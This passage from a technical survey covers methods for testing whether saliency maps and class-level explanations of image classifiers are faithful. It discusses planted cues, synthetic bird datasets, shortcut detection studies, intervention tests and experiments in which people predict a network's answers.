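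Averages over small groups of pictures need caution. If the falls vary between pictures with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average of 10 pictures has a standard error of about 0.095. The bow result is then clearly below 0.45, but 10 pictures are too few to tell whether it is slightly better or worse than random. Reducing the standard error to 0.03 would take 100 pictures of that strategy.

Removing a region tests whether the network needs it, and keeping only that region tests whether it is enough. Using both tests can help show whether the network needs both of two regions or just either one, which a single saliency map does not distinguish.

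The tester should also record the scores of similar classes. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) notes that deletion and insertion don't measure whether an explanation distinguishes a class from a similar one. If masking the hull lowers the scores for "ship" and "ferry" equally, the hull helps the network recognise a vessel but doesn't explain why "ship" scored higher than "ferry".

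## Testing explanations against known answers and human predictions

When two masking tests rank the same saliency methods in opposite orders, nobody can tell which ranking is right. Researchers can avoid this problem by adding a cue to the training images of one class, training a network, and confirming that it relies on the cue. They then know the reason for the network's classification and can check whether an explanation identifies it.

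### Making sure the network uses the planted cue

A network can ignore a planted cue if something else in the picture works just as well. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, compared saliency methods on data built so that the relative importance of features was known, and found that some methods tended to highlight unimportant features. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, objected that the benchmark's assumed answers could be wrong. If a network has to classify backgrounds, and a foreground object is correlated with the class, the network may still use only the background. A map that gives the object no importance would then be correct, but the benchmark would count it as an error.

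To control which feature a network relied on, Zhou and colleagues took photographs of two similar bird species, gave each photograph a new positive or negative label at random with equal odds, and altered only the positive ones, for example by adding a watermark. The bird no longer helps predict the label, so a network that is right far more than half the time must be using the alteration. With 200 test pictures, the chance of getting 190 right by guessing is about one in $10^{44}$.

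A correct map may also mark an area because something is missing there. Suppose positive pictures have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom. The network can recognise a negative picture by the missing watermark at the top, so Zhou and colleagues count both the top and bottom strips as correct in every picture.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether a network relied on a cue by adding that cue to new images. They added a hospital tag to X-rays of one class without changing the labels, trained a network, and pasted the tag onto new X-rays that the network had assigned to other classes. The network's "spurious score" is the share of these X-rays that it then reassigned to the tagged class. If it reassigns 180 of 200, the score is 0.90. They counted a network as reliant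 on a cue if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and every cue they tested.

A high score shows that the tag can override everything else in the picture, but the network might still use the bones when a tag is present. The answer key that Adebayo and colleagues used gives all the importance to the tag, so a map that also marks some bone loses points even though it might be correct. Random labels avoid this problem but make the task more artificial.

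### How much saliency reaches the cue

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-34 networks, each with one of five cues: a watermark, blur, extra noise, or a shift in brightness or hue. They kept the 70% of networks that were right on more than 95% of test pictures, and measured the share of the total saliency inside the altered area $F$,

$$\text{Attr}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i} |s_i|},$$

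where $s_i$ is the saliency of pixel $i$. The right answer is close to 100%. None of the five methods (the input gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) reached it consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% when the altered area covered 40% of the picture. A map of random values would score 40% there, so SHAP covered slightly less than half the distance from chance to the right answer.

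The type of cue made a large difference. Most methods detected a watermark better than the lack of one, so they may mislead people about why a network gave a negative answer. The methods also did not generally mark a cue more strongly as the network learned to depend on it. SHAP did so for watermarks, but the trend was weak or noisy for most other combinations of method and cue.

In another experiment, the bird still partly predicted the label. If 80% of the labels are genuine, the bird alone allows 80% accuracy, the watermark alone 100%, and guessing 50%. The Shapley value, a standard way of dividing credit, averages the accuracy the watermark adds on its own (50 points) and after the bird (20 points). The watermark therefore gets 35 of the 50 points above guessing, or 70%. In general, its share should be at least $1.5 - r$ when a fraction $r$ of the labels is genuine and the network is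 perfect. SHAP followed this pattern for watermarks but not for the other cues, even though it is designed to approximate Shapley values.

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing the planned explanation method before any real audit by training a network that is certain to use a known cue and checking that the method finds it. This advice is easy to follow for class-level methods too, since most of them start from the same saliency maps.

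### Birds with removable parts

Planted watermarks test one cue at a time, but most objects have several parts that matter together. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduced 50 artificial bird species, each with a unique combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail, in 50,000 training and 500 test pictures. Removing a beak means redrawing the bird without it. Some training pictures also lack parts, so the network has already processed incomplete birds. The test therefore avoids the unfamiliar holes that masking creates.

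Because each species is a combination of parts, Hesse and colleagues know which sets of parts are enough to identify it. Suppose a species can be identified by its beak and tail together, or by its wings, eyes and feet together. An explanation that marks the beak and the wings contains half of the first set and a third of the second, so it scores 0.5, the higher of the two. An explanation that marks everything would score 1.0, so a separate score penalises marking parts that don't matter.

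These sets show what an accurate network could use, but not which set it uses. To find out, Hesse and colleagues removed one part at a time and compared the drop in the class score with the importance each explanation gave that part. Like all single edits, this misses parts that can substitute for each other, which is why they acknowledge that their "ground truth" simplifies the network.

All 24 combinations of network and explanation method tested were weak at ranking the parts, although many found roughly the right areas. Integrated gradients was the best general method on average, but the order of the methods changed from one network to another, so a method's good result on one network is weak evidence that it will do well on another.

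ProtoPNet, a network that explains its decisions with prototypes, classifies a picture by comparing patches of it with patches from training pictures, and shows the matching patches as its explanation. In pictures of birds, only 510 of 1,000 patches touched the same part of the bird as the matching training patch. When the parts differ, such as a tail and a beak, the pair tells a person little about why the network matched them. About 26% of the patches touched no part, and 18.5% contained four or five of the five parts.

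Cartoon birds are much simpler than photographs. Hesse and colleagues' results hardly changed when they used real backgrounds and textured parts, but they still recommend testing on natural images as well. *FunnyNodules* (2025), which presents a similar artificial dataset of lung nodules, warns that results on it don't transfer directly to real scans.

### Confirming a shortcut and discovering one

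In all these tests, the researchers know what they are looking for. Adebayo and colleagues asked whether explanations also help someone who doesn't know. They added a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs.

The next table covers pictures with a tag. Each cell gives two SSIM scores, which measure how closely a network's maps match an ideal map of the tag alone, with 1 meaning identical. The first score is for a network that relies on the tag, and the second is for one that doesn't.

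| Method | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The maps match the tag fairly well for the network that uses it, but almost as well for the network that ignores it. For the input gradient on dogs, the match is better for the network that ignores the tag. Someone who audits a single network therefore can't conclude from a bright tag that the network uses it.

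*Feature salience* (2026) found the same in newer experiments on pictures of dogs. A watermark stood out in the maps of five methods whether it had been correlated with the class in training, equally common in both classes, or absent. Edge-detection filters, which use no network, gave similar results. The effect isn't universal, since the watermark ranked only 11th of 12 parts in the zebra network that Hinns and Martens trained without watermarks. A class-level total for "watermark" still needs to be compared with the total from a network trained on images where watermarks didn't predict the class.

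To imitate an auditor who suspects nothing, Adebayo and colleagues compared the two networks' maps on pictures without a tag. For Guided Backpropagation the similarity was 0.64 to 0.75, so an auditor would have had little warning. For the other methods it was only 0.32 to 0.42, so their maps did differ. But two sound networks trained from different starting weights would also have somewhat different maps, and such a difference doesn't point to a tag that isn't in the picture. No method reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers looked for it.

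TCAV, which tests concepts that a person proposes, raised fewer false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, when they were among the proposed concepts. When the tag was left out, the scores of the remaining concepts did not differ significantly between the two networks.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, how likely they would be to recommend a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. Without explanations, the median rating of a defective network was 4. With SmoothGrad maps it was 3, whether or not the researchers had warned people about possible shortcuts. With TCAV it was 3 for people who had not been warned and 2 for those who had, the only group to reject the network. The explanations made people more cautious, but a rating of 3 means they were undecided. People who instead saw the most influential training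 pictures also gave sound networks a 3.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the pessimistic conclusion. It proposes a score for detecting unknown shortcuts that applies to every type of explanation, and argues that some types may be effective. Whether they are depends largely on what counts as detection. If a sound network's explanations differ statistically from a defective one's, the explanations contain information about the shortcut, but an auditor usually has no sound copy of the network for comparison.

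Class-level methods have an advantage here because they examine every picture in a class, including those with the tag. A person still has to notice what a group of pictures has in common. When Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy, they outlined the clusters by hand and already knew the shortcut, so their results are closer to confirming the shortcut than to discovering it.

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) tests discovery more directly by planting 12 "trojans" of three types and measuring how much a tool helps people find them. Trojans are hidden triggers that make a network give a chosen wrong answer. Methods that generate pictures to provoke a certain response did better than saliency maps, but left much room for improvement. These pictures describe a class without starting from any photograph, so they can show a trigger that the auditor's own collection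 lacks.

### Known answers for groups of pictures

*Cluster Paths* (2025) is one of the few benchmarks that score a summary of many pictures. It groups pictures by the clusters their activations fall into at successive layers. In its test, 90% of the training pictures of cats and dogs had a coloured patch, red for cats and blue for dogs. Accuracy fell to 54% when the patches no longer matched the animals, which confirms that the network used the patches. The groups split almost entirely by colour. This is an easy case because the cue was strong and both classes had one. Activations could also split by colour in a network that detects the patches but doesn't use them to classify, so a network trained on randomly coloured patches would be a good comparison.

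Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, look for several shortcuts in one dataset. As in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, they compare three networks: the one under test, one that predicts a suspected attribute, and one trained on balanced data. The earlier paper averaged the rankings of image regions over a whole dataset, whereas they rank the grid cells of each picture separately. They remove from the rankings of the tested network and the attribute network whatever the balanced network's ranking can predict, then correlate what remains. If the tested network and the attribute network still favour the same cells, those cells suggest a shortcut. Clustering the results for all pictures gives a set of typical patterns instead of a single average map.

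Achara and colleagues tested these patterns on five datasets by suppressing the suspected shortcut areas inside the network and amplifying the areas that belong to the real task. This generally reduced the differences in performance between subgroups, and on most datasets and networks the groups' maps gave better guidance than the alternatives. These results are useful evidence that a summary can capture something real. But the auditor still has to name the attribute in advance, so the method can show where a suspected shortcut operates but cannot find shortcuts nobody suspected. It also multiplies the two networks' remainders in each cell, so a cell where both are unusually low, say −1.5 and −1.2, counts as +1.8 in favour of a shortcut.

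*Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (2026) uses a simulation to test how highly an explanation ranks a known true concept among others that merely tend to occur with it. With 15 or more accompanying concepts, the explanation usually failed to rank the true concept first when the concept detector gave a random picture with the concept a higher score than one without it 75% of the time. Errors in the detector can therefore make a class-level explanation name the wrong concept even if the rest of the method works.

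*Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tests discovery by withholding known concepts from training and checking whether the method finds them. Sparse autoencoders recovered "person" and "toilet", while the best "person" cluster from k-means responded to roads. These results show which concepts are present in the features, but they don't show whether a classifier uses them.

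### An intervention test for a claim about a class

A real network has no planted cue, but a class-level explanation usually makes a claim definite enough to test. For example, *UNBOX* (2026) reports that water, waves or marine animals often trigger the "snorkel" class of a ResNet50, with or without a snorkel, but it gives only selected examples as evidence. Removing the water from pictures of snorkels and adding it to other pictures would test the claim.

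Suppose an explanation attributes a fifth of a network's "horse" predictions to a source tag. The tester takes 500 new pictures that the network classifies as horses. The explanation assigns 100 of them to the tag and 400 to the animal, and 60 of those 400 happen to have a tag as well. The tester also takes 200 pictures of sheep and cattle, all correctly classified. The results might be:

| Pictures | Edit | Predictions that change |
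|---|---|---|
| 100 assigned to the tag | remove the tag | 80 |
| the same 100 | remove an equal patch elsewhere | 6 |
| 60 assigned to the animal | remove the tag | 4 |
| the same 60 | remove an equal patch elsewhere | 3 |
| 200 sheep and cattle | add the tag | 130, to "horse" |
| the same 200 | add a blank label of equal size | 6, to "horse" |

The same program should fill both kinds of hole, so that any traces of editing affect both results. After subtracting the changes caused by editing alone, removing the tag changed 74 of the first 100 predictions. If four pictures changed under both edits, the standard error is about 5 and the range is roughly 65 to 83. The tag was therefore decisive in 13% to 17% of the 500 horse pictures. The explanation is right about the shortcut and about most of the pictures, but its figure of "a fifth" is too high.

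Some pictures may contain two features that are each sufficient for the classifier's answer. If a horse is clearly visible, the classifier may still answer "horse" without the tag, even if the tag alone would also have been enough. The tester can check this by painting out the horse and leaving the tag. If the answer is still "horse", the tag was sufficient but not necessary, and the explanation should specify whether it identifies sufficient or necessary features.

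Different results would refute different parts of the claim:

- If removing the tag changed no more predictions than removing other patches, and adding it changed nothing either, the network doesn't rely on the tag, however brightly the heat maps mark it.
- If removing the tag had the same large effect on the 60 pictures assigned to the animal, the tag would matter but the explanation would have sorted the pictures wrongly.
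- If removal worked but adding the tag to sheep did not, the tag would count only together with something else, such as a horse-like outline.
- If a blank label turned as many sheep into horses as the tag did, the real cue would be a pale rectangle, and "source tag" would be the wrong name for it.

Before running the test, the tester should decide how large an effect the claim requires. A copy of the network trained on pictures without tags is a further control, since adding a tag should barely change its output.

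Edits can fail, so someone has to exclude pictures in which the tag is still visible or the horse has changed. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), which studies how a cue's influence develops inside a network, does this. It also keeps only the pictures in which removing the cue lowers the class score enough. This second filter makes sense for studying cues that are known to matter, but in a test of whether the network relies on a cue, it would remove the pictures that count against that claim. Whoever checks the edits should therefore not see the network's predictions for the edited pictures.

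Generative models now make it feasible to edit features that are harder to remove than tags, such as the colour of a bird's breast. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) builds pairs of natural-looking pictures that differ in a single attribute or object, and uses a classifier to check the changes. People also checked every object-removal pair that remained after the classifier check. *SUB* (2025) provides 38,400 artificial pictures of birds, each with one attribute replaced, to test whether a model's concept predictions follow the change.

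### Can people predict the network's answers?

An explanation can pass all these tests and still be useless to its readers. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) measured usefulness by whether people learned to predict the network's answers. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the network's answers and saliency maps, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures without maps. One comparison group saw no maps, and another saw maps of what stands out to the human eye, computed without the network. The 1,150 participants each did one task with at most one kind of map.

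In the first task, a network distinguished huskies from wolves largely by the background. In the second, a network told apart two families of leaves that lay people can't easily separate. In the third, a ResNet50 often confused kit foxes with red foxes. These are the percentages of correct predictions in the last round, where guessing would give about 50:

| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
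|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Computed without the network | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Input gradient | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2 | 85.3 | 58.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |
| Occlusion | 78.1 | 82.9 | 55.1 |
| Gradient × input | 67.9 | 79.5 | 62.6 |

With about 30 people per group and seven questions each, each figure has a standard error of about 2.4 to 3.4 points, which means many of the small differences are not meaningful. Over all three rounds, Grad-CAM, occlusion (which covers one area of the image at a time) and SmoothGrad helped significantly with the huskies and wolves. The input gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped with the leaves, but no method helped with the foxes.

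Deletion scores did not predict which maps would be useful, and some of the least useful methods had the best scores. The experiment can't show whether this is because people find faithful maps hard to learn from or because deletion measures faithfulness badly. Colin and colleagues found that usefulness was better predicted by how similar the highlighted areas of the two classes look. A map that marks a snowy background can help without further explanation, but one that marks a fox's ears doesn't help if both kinds of fox have similar ears and the reader doesn't know which property of the ears matters.

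This suggests that concepts might help where maps fail, and later studies have adapted the design to test them. In *VisionLogic* (2025), participants study concept-based explanations and then predict the model's answers from the pictures alone, while a control group never sees an explanation. *ConSim* (2025) suits class-level explanations especially well, because the participant first receives a general description of the model, then sees examples with the model's answers, and then predicts its answers for new examples. The participant can be a language model, which makes large comparisons practical. But a language model can easily keep track of 50 concepts, so its success doesn't guarantee that people would succeed too.

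*ConEx* (2026) gave 58 people an easier task. They saw a picture with one concept highlighted and chose the best match from five concept explanations, judged whether each was recognisable, and described it in a word or two. High scores would show that people understand the concepts and agree on their names, but not that the network uses those concepts.

### Why a convincing explanation may still be wrong

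People tend to find an explanation convincing when it matches what they would have looked at themselves. If a heat map marks the horse, the viewer concludes that the network recognised the horse and that the map is good. *AttributionLab* (2023) calls this confirmation bias. The network may have used something else, in which case a map that marks the horse is wrong even though it looks right. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) makes the same point about concepts, which can correctly describe a picture even when irrelevant evidence determines the prediction.

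Some explanations are plausible by design. Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, explain bee classifications with expert-written rules, such as a green head and thorax, pollen on the hind legs and no fuzzy body. Their program selects the rule that best fits the predicted species and features. An entomologist would probably approve of the result, and it may teach a beginner to identify bees. But Mirhaji and colleagues state that the rule does not reconstruct the classifier's decision process. If the classifier recognised the species by the flower the bee sits on, the explanation could be the same.

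Asking people to predict the network's answers is a stricter test than asking whether they approve of an explanation, but a false explanation can still pass. Suppose a network answers "wolf" whenever there is snow, and people are told that it responds to thick winter fur. If fur and snow are both present or both absent in 90% of the pictures, people who believe the explanation will predict the network's answer correctly 90% of the time. Similarly, participants in the retina study could have improved simply by trusting the network more.

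Including edited pictures in the test solves this problem. If the tester replaces the snow with grass and leaves the coat unchanged, people who learned "winter coat" will wrongly predict that the network still outputs "wolf", while those who learned "snow" will predict its output correctly.
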